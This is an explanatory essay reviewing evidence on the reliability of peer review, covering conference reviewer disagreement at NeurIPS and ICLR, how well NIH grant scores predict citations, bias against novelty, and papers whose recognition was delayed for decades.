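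Only 9.2% of rejected papers reached the top tenth of the journal that finally published them. Paine and Fox also present this as reassuring, but an ordinary paper has a 10% chance, so the rejected papers were close to ordinary on this measure. The survey also omits manuscripts that nobody ever published, and at the five journals where the researchers could check, authors reported a rejection rate well under three-quarters of the true one.

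*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracks papers rejected by a single journal on computer simulation of societies. Those that later appeared in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the papers the journal accepted. Again the editors did well on average, though an average can hide a few rejected papers that became highly influential.

### Two committees and the same papers

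Machine learning relies mainly on conferences to review and publish research, as medicine relies on journals. Several reviewers score each submission, the authors reply, and a senior researcher recommends acceptance or rejection. The field has also run an experiment that would be almost impossible in other fields, because journals forbid submitting a paper to more than one of them at a time.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a leading conference, and sent about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the outcome for the 166 papers that completed the process.

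| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Committees choosing at random with the same acceptance rates would have disagreed on about 39%. Only about half of the papers that one committee accepted were also accepted by the other, but the sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%.

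To explain the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modeled each review score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed this harshness or generosity, the shared and personal parts contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27).

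Seven years later the conference had grown more than fivefold, and its chairs repeated the test to learn whether its decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, again found a high level of noise. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, puts the rate of disagreement at 23.0%, slightly below the 2014 figure. Growth had not made the decisions noticeably more arbitrary. The chairs' analysis suggested that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more papers would do little harm.

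Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees can agree perfectly and still choose badly, as two committees would if both selected papers by the number of references. They add that if reviewers must make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary. A paper rejected through bad luck can be accepted at the next conference, but one rejected because of a prejudice everyone shares will keep being rejected.

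### Crowding near the cutoff

The conferences have kept growing. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, reviewed 4,833 papers in its 2023 round and 40,458 in its 2027 round. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used the public first-round ratings to estimate how this growth has affected strong papers.

In their model, each paper has a quality s, with a variance of 1 across papers. A reviewer sees s plus an error with variance v, so two reviewers' ratings of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + v). Fitting the model to the real ratings gave a v of 2.73 in 2023 and 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. The researchers then simulated each year's conference, accepting the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings. The simulated conference rejected about one in eight of the papers in the top tenth by true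 quality in 2023, and a quarter of them in 2027.

At least until 2025, the ratings don't support careless reviewing as the explanation, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025 than in 2023. Instead, the variance between papers shrank by a third. The share of ratings that were an 8, meaning a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. By 2025, six in ten ratings were a 5 or a 6, the marks just below and just above the acceptance threshold.

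As the scores of strong papers move closer to the cutoff, ordinary disagreement among reviewers leads to more rejections. If one harsh reviewer lowers a paper's average by half a point, a paper that was a full point above the cutoff is still accepted, but one that was only a quarter of a point above it is rejected. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether outstanding work has become a smaller share of submissions or reviewers have grown reluctant to give an 8.

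Gradual crowding raised the risk for a top-tenth paper from 13% in 2023 to 17% in 2026. Most of the jump to 25% in 2027 came from changes to the process. Reviewers that year had four rating levels instead of six, and each paper had about three reviews instead of about four. This left so few possible averages that 21% of the simulated papers had an average exactly at the cutoff, and the simulation chose among them at random. Returning to the 2026 number of reviews would take about 33,000 more reviews, or fifty working years, and would recover less than half of what the accepted list lost in 2027.

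These are simulations of first-round scores, and ICLR makes its real decisions after authors have replied to reviewers. Final scores agree more closely, and Huang found no significant trend in them up to 2025. But most of the changes after the first round are increases in low ratings, and when Arbuzov and colleagues replayed those changes without adding any new information about the papers, the accepted list got worse. Real replies do contain information, so the actual effect may be better. At NeurIPS in 2021, where the effect could be measured, discussion raised the correlation between the two committees' average scores only from 0.575 to 0.586.

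"Quality" in this model means only the judgement that reviewers share. A paper that nearly all of them underrate counts as poor, so the one-in-four figure measures bad luck but not shared misjudgement. Detecting shared misjudgement requires comparing scores with later outcomes.

### Why scores can look useless among accepted papers

Cortes and Lawrence compared review scores with citations seven years later for the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which they had chaired. Among the 414 papers presented, the correlation between scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers could identify poor papers well but were bad at identifying good ones.

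Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, suggest that the near-zero figure is probably due to range restriction. Accepted papers already have high scores that differ little from one another, so there is little variation with which to predict later influence. Scores could still be a useful guide across all submissions.

The size of the effect can be calculated. Let ρ be the correlation across all submissions, and let u be the spread (standard deviation) of scores within the selected group divided by the spread across all submissions. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference selects on scores alone, the correlation within the group is

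ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Suppose the correlation across all submissions was 0.30. Accepting the top quarter gives u = 0.49, so the correlation among accepted papers would be 0.15. For the remaining three-quarters, u is 0.73 and the correlation would be 0.22, the value Cortes and Lawrence found. Range restriction can therefore explain much of the contrast between the two groups, but probably not all of it. The observed correlation of 0.05 among accepted papers is still about two standard errors below 0.15, so reviewers may have been a little worse at ranking good papers than bad ones. Cortes and Lawrence also traced only about half of the rejected papers, and the rest might have changed the result.

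A study of 167 articles that the American Sociological Review published in the 1970s found no significant relation between review scores and citations, but the same caution applies because it covered only accepted papers. According to Clancy, the researchers offered another explanation, that the reviewers weren't trying to predict influence. Few of the reviewers' comments concerned the choice of topic, and most dealt with general impressions or the soundness of the argument. In 2014, NeurIPS reviewers did answer a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers predicted influence better than the main score did, but the correlation among accepted papers was still weak, at 0.16.

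### Looking for good papers among the rejected

Recent data suggest that searching rejected papers from the highest review score down would not be a good way to find missed successes. In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,365 machine learning papers that conferences had rejected and other outlets later published, then sorted the 1,000 most cited into tenths by citation count. The top tenth averaged about 35 times as many citations as the bottom tenth (214 against 6.1), but its average human rating was only about a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale (5.32 against 5.06). Some of the tenths in between had lower ratings than the bottom one.

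Rasool and colleagues chose these 1,000 papers by their later citations, and all had been rejected, so their ratings fell in a narrow band. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well reviewers rank submissions in general. Rasool and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.49 between human ratings and citations for the same papers, which is hard to reconcile with average ratings that differ so little.

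In one study, researchers trained a language model to predict citations from the opening pages of a manuscript and tested it on rejected papers. For papers that first became public after June 2024, the underlying model's cutoff date, its ratings correlated with citations at 0.65, compared with 0.39 for the human ratings. Manuscripts evidently contain clues that reviewers don't use, although some of these clues may show only that the topic is fashionable.

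Authors can partly predict which of their own papers will be cited most. In January 2023, just after the submission deadline for ICML, another major machine learning conference, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions from best to worst. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, counted citations up to November 2024. Papers ranked first by their authors averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those ranked last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author.

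Authors ranked 17 of the 22 papers first among their own submissions, but chance alone would produce a large share of first places, because an author with two submissions has to rank one of them first. Reviewers did nearly as well, giving 14 of the same 22 papers the highest score among an author's submissions. Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage over the reviewers depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first and the reviewers scored below the authors' other work. That comparison included only 280 authors, so moving this one paper would have closed the gap.

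The evidence that authors predict citations better than reviewers is more convincing among rejected papers. Those that authors ranked first averaged 12.4 citations and those they ranked last averaged 6.4, while those that reviewers scored highest and lowest averaged 10.0 and 9.2. The result held after Su and colleagues adjusted for self-citation and for how early a paper went online, since authors might promote their favourites more. But an author's ranking can't be used to compare papers by different people, which is mostly what a conference has to do.

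### Bad luck and shared misjudgement

ICML rejected seven of those 22 highly cited papers, nearly a third. Random disagreement between reviewers can't easily explain so many rejections. The 22 are about 1.4% of the papers that Su and colleagues tracked. With the noise that Arbuzov and colleagues estimated for ICLR in 2023, a paper in the top 1.4% for quality as reviewers perceive it would be rejected only about one time in fifty. That is a rough calculation for a different conference, and citations involve luck too, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the seven were rejected because reviewers were rewarding something other than what later researchers found worth citing.

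If a strong paper has a one in four chance of being rejected through bad luck, and each conference judges it independently, three conferences in a row will reject it only about one time in 64. Resubmitting therefore almost always overcomes bad luck, but it helps much less when reviewers everywhere have the same objection.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, list some well-known rejections, which are only illustrations. In 2014, the year of the two-committee experiment, NeurIPS rejected a paper on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small neural network to imitate a larger one. ICLR at first rejected Adam, a method for adjusting a network during training that became a standard tool, and then reversed the decision. NeurIPS also rejected one of ICLR's best papers of 2025 the year before, according to its senior author, who said that its key contributions had not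 changed significantly in between.

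## Grant panels: judging work before it is done

Grant panels judge an applicant's idea and the plan for testing it before anyone knows the result, whereas journal and conference reviewers judge finished work. Of the expert judgements that researchers have measured on a large scale, grant review comes closest to judging an early technical idea.

Some grant panels judge work that is already partly done, so their decisions are not always judgments of early ideas. The physicist Richard Muller complained in 1980 that American funding agencies "expect a proposal to outline the anticipated discoveries". The philosopher Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, quotes the remark and adds that scientists often apply for money to do research they already have under way, then spend it on their next project.

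Most of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Up to three panel members read each application and give it preliminary scores, considering the importance of the problem, the approach, the innovation, the applicant's skill and the working environment. The panel drops the weakest 40 to 50%, then meets to discuss the rest, and every member scores each one anonymously. The NIH averages these scores and converts the average into a percentile, which ranks the application against the others that the panel reviewed that year. An application at the 5th percentile did better than about 95% of its rivals. The NIH funds applications starting with the lowest percentiles until the money runs out, which in recent years has usually happened between the 10th and the 20th.

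### What the scores predict

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha carried out the largest study of these scores in 2015, which Clancy summarises. For 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, they counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years and the citations those papers had received by 2013. They left out rejected applications, so the comparison did not include the effect of the funding itself.

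A score that was one standard deviation worse, about ten percentile points, went with 19% fewer citations. Part of this gap arose because panels favour applicants with strong records, whose papers would probably do well anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared applications that the same panel judged in the same year, from applicants with similar publications, grants, careers and institutions. The gap was still 15%, so the panels had learned something from the plans that they couldn't have found in a CV.

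The scores were most informative about exceptional work. Grants that scored near 0, the best score, produced about twice as many papers in the most cited 0.1% as otherwise similar grants that scored near 10. Clancy finds this unimpressive, since a very accurate panel's favourites might have produced about ten times as many.

About 1% of the grants had scores worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out. NIH staff had made exceptions for them, and they earned more citations than expected from their scores. A second reviewer can evidently find some of the good projects that a panel scored poorly, at least when choosing very few.

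Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, grants with scores of 2 or better were more productive, but differences between scores from 3 to 20 predicted productivity poorly. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of the group, its selection would have included 58% of the more cited half, compared with 50% if it had chosen at random. Among the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers only identify the top 20% of applications and that the NIH choose among them at random or by its own priorities.

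The two teams disagree more about how to interpret the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Fang and colleagues found that grants received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each extra percentile point in their score. Scores within their group had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a typical difference in score corresponded to about 54 citations. The standard deviation of the citations themselves was about 600. Scores therefore explain (54/600)², or less than 1%, of the variation in citations. But the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 20 corresponds to about 190 citations, and the average grant in Li and Agha's full data received 291. Scores are therefore useful to a funder that makes thousands of awards, even though they are close to useless for predicting how one project will do.

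Clancy's best guess is that the conclusions differ because Fang and colleagues analysed raw citation counts, while Li and Agha analysed percentage differences. A few grants draw thousands of citations and dominate the raw counts. Fang and colleagues' cutoff of 20 also weakened the correlation through range restriction, as at NeurIPS.

Their finding that neighbouring scores were indistinguishable is weaker evidence than it appears. With about 4,900 grants at each percentile, luck alone would typically make the averages of two neighbouring groups differ by about 12 citations, more than the 9.6 they were looking for. Their practical point still holds. Many awards depend on a difference of about five points, which corresponds to about 50 citations, and luck affects an individual project's citations by far more than that.

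### Projects that the panel had turned down

Neither analysis covers unfunded applications. In 2009, however, the US economic stimulus act gave the NIH $1.7 billion for research projects that it would not normally have supported. Park, Lee and Kim compared these projects, which fell below the usual funding cutoff, with those above it.

Clancy reports that 7% of the normally funded projects produced a paper in the most cited 5%, compared with 4% of the stimulus projects. The normally funded projects also produced 13% more papers, and the stimulus projects' best papers drew 7% fewer citations. The panels had chosen well on average, but if the NIH had funded equal numbers of both kinds, more than a third of the projects with a paper that highly cited would have come from the group it normally rejects.

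Park, Lee and Kim couldn't compare applications just above the cutoff with those just below it. Their normally funded group includes the applications with the best scores, where panels are most accurate, so the gap at the cutoff is probably smaller than 7% against 4%. The stimulus projects were also good applications that had missed funding, not a random sample of all rejected ones, and the results don't cover applications that panels discarded without discussion.

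### How far reviewers agree

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues re-created the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

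Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out that range restriction affects this result too, because the NIH had already funded all 25 applications, which puts them in roughly the top 18%. With only 83 ratings, the true reliability (the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between applications rather than reviewers) could also have been as high as 0.14. When Erosheva and colleagues used the full range of applications to the NIH and to another reviewing body, they found reliabilities above 0.6. That figure presumably describes the average of about three reviewers' scores, since most earlier studies they list put a single reviewer's reliability between 0.14 and 0.41.

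The largest study so far, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for an application's average score. The single-reviewer figures are close to the correlations of 0.19 to 0.27 between ICLR reviewers, so experts seem to disagree about plans roughly as much as about finished papers. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. Specialists chosen for their expertise disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had expected them to agree more.

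So Pier and colleagues' result doesn't describe peer review as a whole well, but it is relevant to the choices funders find hardest, those among good applications. Discussion doesn't remove the problem. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement in the mock panels on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance.

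### Do panels penalise novelty?

Critics of grant review say that panels mark new ideas down, whereas random disagreement should hurt conventional and unconventional proposals about equally. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested the critics' claim in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) by altering a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the endocrine (hormone) system. Each of 142 evaluators scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. Some evaluators specialized in these diseases, and others had never published on them.

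Boudreau and colleagues separated how close a proposal is to the evaluator's own work from how new it is to everyone. Closeness differs between evaluators of the same proposal, so the proposal's quality can't explain why specialists give it lower marks than outsiders do. The closest evaluators gave scores 1.1 points lower than the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more of a proposal's problems, while its merits are easier for anyone to see. Using only the closest evaluators would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking.

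That severity may be useful, since Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the specialists' ranking was more informative than the average of a larger, less expert group. They also cite a study by Li of real NIH panels, which found the opposite bias, in favour of researchers close to the panel members. But those panel members knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications together.

Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its standard index terms that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Evaluation scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel proposals by about as much as the difference between the scores of close and distant evaluators. Across all the scores, the simple correlation with novelty was only −0.03, so any penalty falls on the most novel proposals.

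Random assignment can't show what causes this fall in scores, because a proposal is equally novel for everyone who scores it. Very novel proposals might have other weaknesses, or might be less likely to succeed. Boudreau and colleagues tried to rule out the first explanation statistically and say they cannot rule out the second. They didn't use the projects' later results, so nobody can tell from their data whether the evaluators were unfair or sensible.

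Journals are more receptive to novelty than grant panels. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, counting a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that papers rarely cite together. Novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted than others that reviewers were similarly enthusiastic about. An earlier version (2021) found that at the top journal, editors strongly favoured novelty while reviewers were neutral. Reviewers did not disagree more about novel manuscripts, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022). Teplitskiy says journals favour novel work "that is well situated in the existing literature".

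The two results are compatible. Journal referees can see whether an idea worked, which is what worries a grant panel most. An editor can also accept a paper that left the referees lukewarm, whereas the medical school ranked proposals by their average score. Journals see only projects that somebody managed to carry out, so they never receive novel ideas that were abandoned for lack of a grant. The two teams also measured novelty differently, and either measure would miss an idea that uses familiar elements to contradict an accepted theory.

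Citation data can't easily settle whether novel projects deserve lower scores. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers vary more in the attention they eventually get, tend to gain recognition late, and are less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. Li and Agha stopped counting citations in 2013, which gave their most recent grants only about five years. If panels underrate novel projects and early citations also understate their value, the panels' scores will look more accurate than they are.

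### Has science become more conservative?

Stanford thinks the problem has grown over two centuries. Before the middle of the nineteenth century, he writes, most scientists had private means or another job, and could pursue ideas that their colleagues thought foolish. The professional scientists who followed needed their colleagues' good opinion to earn a living, but could still choose their own methods. After the Second World War, governments began to pay for research through competitive proposals, so a scientist now has to convince a panel before starting. Large projects have since put more young researchers under senior ones, who avoid risk because they need steady grants to pay everybody. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably better than their predecessors at testing theories but worse at thinking of fundamentally new ones.

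Stanford's most concrete evidence of growing conservatism concerns age. The median age at which researchers with a PhD won their first major NIH grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Scientists under 40 received more than half of the NIH's competitive research awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. These figures show that young scientists control less of the money, but they are evidence of growing conservatism only if young scientists also have bolder ideas, an assumption he takes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn.

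Much of the remaining evidence is opinion. In one survey, two-thirds of applicants to the US National Science Foundation agreed that it was unlikely to fund high-risk exploratory research. Stanford admits that disappointed applicants might say this under any system, and gives more weight to the senior funding officials who say it too. He also cites a 1977 experiment in which referees rated a manuscript's methods more highly when its conclusions matched their presumed views. This is better evidence of bias than a general preference for orthodox conclusions would be, because a method's soundness doesn't depend on whether the referee likes the result. But the experiment tested reviews of papers, not grants, and it doesn't show that the bias has grown.

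Boudreau and colleagues found that scores fell for the most novel proposals, as Stanford would predict, and at the stage he worries about most. Teplitskiy and colleagues' finding does little to answer him, because a journal's preference for novel work comes too late to help someone who couldn't get funding. Li and Agha's results are harder to reconcile with his view. If panels rewarded only safe work, they should not have been at their best when picking out projects that led to the most cited 0.1% of papers, although Li and Agha had data only on funded projects. None of these researchers compared modern panels with the patrons and private incomes that came before them, so the historical half of Stanford's argument remains untested.

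Studies of review scores would miss one of the mechanisms Stanford describes. Applicants who expect a panel to dislike risk will tone down their plans or choose safer ones, and the studies include only proposals that were submitted. Stanford accepts that funding more unorthodox work would also mean funding more projects that achieve nothing. Independence from panels does not guarantee recognition either. Gregor Mendel, whom Stanford counts among the amateurs, was a monk and needed no panel's approval for his experiments, but his results were still neglected.

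## Ideas that wait decades for recognition

Biologists neglected Mendel's work for 35 years, and there is no rejection letter giving their reasons. But neglect shows up in citation records, and anyone with a large database of them can look for it.

In 1980 Eugene Garfield, whose company produced the Science Citation Index, wrote about "delayed recognition," in which others hardly cite a paper for years and then cite it heavily. Since 2004 most researchers have called such a paper a "sleeping beauty," Anthony van Raan's term.

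### The beauty coefficient

Early searches for sleeping beauties relied on cutoffs, such as at most one citation a year for ten years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, proposed a measure without any. Plot a paper's citations year by year, and draw a straight line from the count in the year of publication to the count in the peak year. For each year up to the peak, take the shortfall below the line and divide it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum is the beauty coefficient:

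B = sum, from t = 0 to t = p, of (line at t − citations at t) / max(1, citations at t)

Here t is the paper's age in years and p is its age at the peak.

| Citations in years 0 to 5 | Shortfall below the line | Shortfall after division | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 0 | 20 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

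The line is the same in all three rows. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a coefficient of 0, and one cited mostly early can have a negative coefficient. Because of the division, early citations lower the coefficient sharply. A paper whose citations stay at half the height of the line has half the shortfall of an uncited paper, but only a fifth of the coefficient.

B combines the length of the wait with the size of the peak. For a paper with no citations before its peak, B equals the peak count times (p − 1)/2, where p is the number of years to the peak. A paper that peaks at 100 citations after 5 years scores 200, and so does one that peaks at 10 citations after 41 years. Ke and colleagues define the awakening year as the year in which the citation curve is farthest from the line. In the top row of the table, that is year 4, just before the jump.

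### Twenty-two million papers

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences, published between 1900 and 2011. The values ran from about −12 to 11,600, with no gap separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping them in date order, the highest B was 30. A real 1951 physics paper on magnetic compounds of manganese scored 1,722, so chance does not explain the high values.

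The 15 papers with the highest coefficients all waited at least 46 years for recognition, and 13 of them waited more than 48. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest coefficients, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. Ke and colleagues suggest that a paper often revives because another discipline suddenly finds it relevant, though their figure covers all of a paper's citations and does not show who cited it first.

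The analysis left out another 12.8 million papers that nobody had cited, so it does not count any good ideas still overlooked among them as sleeping beauties.

### How rare are they?

By contrast, Glänzel and Garfield's *The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (2004) had found that researchers neglected at first and later heavily cited only 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 per 10,000. The underlying study, Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs's *Better Late Than Never*, shows how much that number depends on the rule for counting a paper as neglected and later heavily cited.

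| Citations at first | Citations later, up to 2000 | Papers found | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in three years | At least 100 | 77 | 1.7 |
| At most 1 in three years | At least 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 60 | 1.3 |
| At most 2 in five years | At least 100 | 29 | 0.6 |
| At most 2 in five years | At least 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 16 | 0.4 |

The beauty coefficient has the same problem. Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2021) point out in *Delayed Recognition* that counting sleeping beauties still requires choosing a threshold. A threshold of 33.21 makes 1% of Ke and colleagues' papers sleeping beauties, or 100 per 10,000. A threshold of 317.93 leaves 1,000 papers, or about 0.45 per 10,000. A paper can pass the lower threshold with no citations for ten years and then eight in its best year, which few people would call a neglected breakthrough. Passing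 the higher one takes something like twenty years without a citation, followed by a peak of 34 in one year. The estimate of 1.3 per 10,000 falls between the two, and the two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest.

Glänzel and colleagues followed their papers for 21 years, too short a period to detect waits as long as those at the top of Ke and colleagues' list.

Whether a paper qualifies as a case of delayed recognition can depend on whether self-citations count. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, found that other researchers cited Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition only 10 times in its first 25 years. The article is a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, which exclude self-citations, but it fails Garfield's own criteria, which include them, because he had cited it 16 times by 1990.

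Glänzel and Garfield also concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years. The figure of 1.3 per 10,000 cannot establish this, because it is a share of all papers, not of significant ones. Assuming all 60 late successes were significant, they made up 1.3% of significant papers if one paper in 100 was significant, but 13% if only one in 1,000 was.

The data are better for estimating how often neglected papers later become important than how often important papers were neglected at first. Of the 1980 papers, 25% had received more than 15 citations by 2000, compared with 0.3% of those that nobody cited in their first five years. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) examined just over a million physics papers that had averaged at most one citation a year for ten years. Only 389 of them, or about one in 2,700, averaged five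 or more a year over the next ten. Forty-one averaged at least ten a year, and seven at least twenty. A random search of old, rarely cited papers would therefore almost never find one that later mattered.

### Few citations without neglect

Citation counts can make a paper look neglected when it was not. Glänzel and colleagues found a psychology paper, on judging how well a statistical model fits its data, that looked neglected in the science index they used. But researchers had cited it frequently since 1981 in journals covered by the separate social science index, more than 2,000 times in all. Van Raan's list of neglected papers includes two from a three-part series on colliding black holes, and he suspects that readers cited only the first part.

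Karl Pearson's 1901 paper has the longest wait on Ke and colleagues' list, with an awakening year of 2002. It introduced principal component analysis, which summarises many related measurements with a few new variables. Scientists did not ignore the method for 101 years. People avoided it until computers became widespread because the calculations were so laborious, according to *A multi-division convolutional neural network-based plant identification system*, but computers were widespread well before 2002. People who use the method also disagree about whom to cite for it. The plant identification paper names Harold Hotelling as the originator, in 1933, whereas *A Sensor Data Fusion System Based on k-Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* names Pearson. The awakening year probably reflects changes in citation habits as well as in use.

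The 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen is harder to classify. They used a thought experiment about two separated particles to argue that quantum mechanics describes reality incompletely. Redner (2005), in *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review*, found that papers in the Physical Review journals cited it 36 times before 1980 and 456 times from then to June 2003. Ke and colleagues dated its awakening to 1994. Yet physicists had known about the paper from the start, and Niels Bohr published a rebuttal in the same journal within months.

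Redner attributes the revival to quantum information, the study of computing and communicating with quantum systems. Researchers in that field make practical use of the link between separated particles, which Einstein and his co-authors had treated as a sign that quantum theory was incomplete. The late citations show that the thought experiment was fruitful, but not that its conclusion was right or that physicists in 1935 were wrong to reject it.

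### What ends the wait

Sometimes an idea gains recognition when experimenters catch up with theory. Five papers from the 1950s and 1960, including the manganese paper that scored 1,722, described how certain magnetic materials conduct electricity. Citations to all five surged in the 1990s. Redner credits new ways of making and measuring thin films, the size of the effect that experimenters then found, and the clever name "colossal" magnetoresistance. Increased computing power can also bring recognition to old ideas, as it later did for neural networks.

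In a 1994 paper, Takeda and Shiraishi of the Japanese telephone company NTT calculated the structure of sheets of silicon one atom thick. Hardly anyone cited the paper for about 15 years. Then interest in graphene, the carbon equivalent, led other theorists to the same question in 2009, and experimenters reported the first signs of such silicon sheets in 2010.

Other papers become known for a use that has little to do with their original argument. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published an anthropological study of how a small group split in two, with a map of the friendships among its members. The paper attracted little notice for about thirty years. Then Girvan and Newman used the map to test a method for finding communities in networks, and it became a standard benchmark in network science. Authors can also draw attention to their own overlooked work. J. McDonald's 1994 paper on dark matter began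 to attract attention after another group cited it in 2001. McDonald then cited it several times and in 2007 posted it online again, noting that it had contained the first detailed analysis of its subject.

Van Raan found that 53% of 389 sleeping beauties in physics belonged to at least one applied field, judging by the subject categories of their journals. First results for chemistry put the share at about 70%. He calls these applied papers potential "sleeping innovations". Applied work can therefore go unrecognized for years, as abstract theory can, but the percentages don't show that it does so more often, because he does not report what share of all physics papers is applied. MIT and Cambridge produced the most sleeping beauties in physics, and the distribution across countries was close to that of physics papers in general, so the papers did not come mainly from obscure places.

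All of these explanations were made in hindsight. In *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018) compared 315 papers that were recognised late with papers that had succeeded quickly and with a random sample, on features such as length and number of authors. They concluded that nobody could have predicted which papers would be recognised late.

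### Premature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent tried to define "ahead of its time." He proposed that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. Scientists could apply this test without waiting to see whether the idea succeeds.

Stent's main example was the 1944 discovery by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty that DNA could pass a hereditary trait from one strain of bacteria to another. Most biologists at the time assumed that genes were made of protein. They thought that DNA, like starch, was too monotonous to carry information, since it only repeated the same four units. At a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics, only one of the 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery's result, although Erwin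 Chargaff had by then shown that the proportions of the four units vary between species. Opinion changed within months in 1952, when Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that an infecting virus puts mostly DNA into the cell and leaves most of its protein outside.

A search for papers with few early citations would have missed the 1944 paper by Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, which gave evidence that genes are made of DNA. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, reports that scientists cited it more than 300 times in the following decade. Many of them took no position on what it meant, and textbooks still described genes as proteins, or as protein combined with DNA, into the late 1950s. Joshua Lederberg (1972), in *Reply to H. V. Wyatt*, recalled that the work was so familiar that geneticists often saw no need to cite it.

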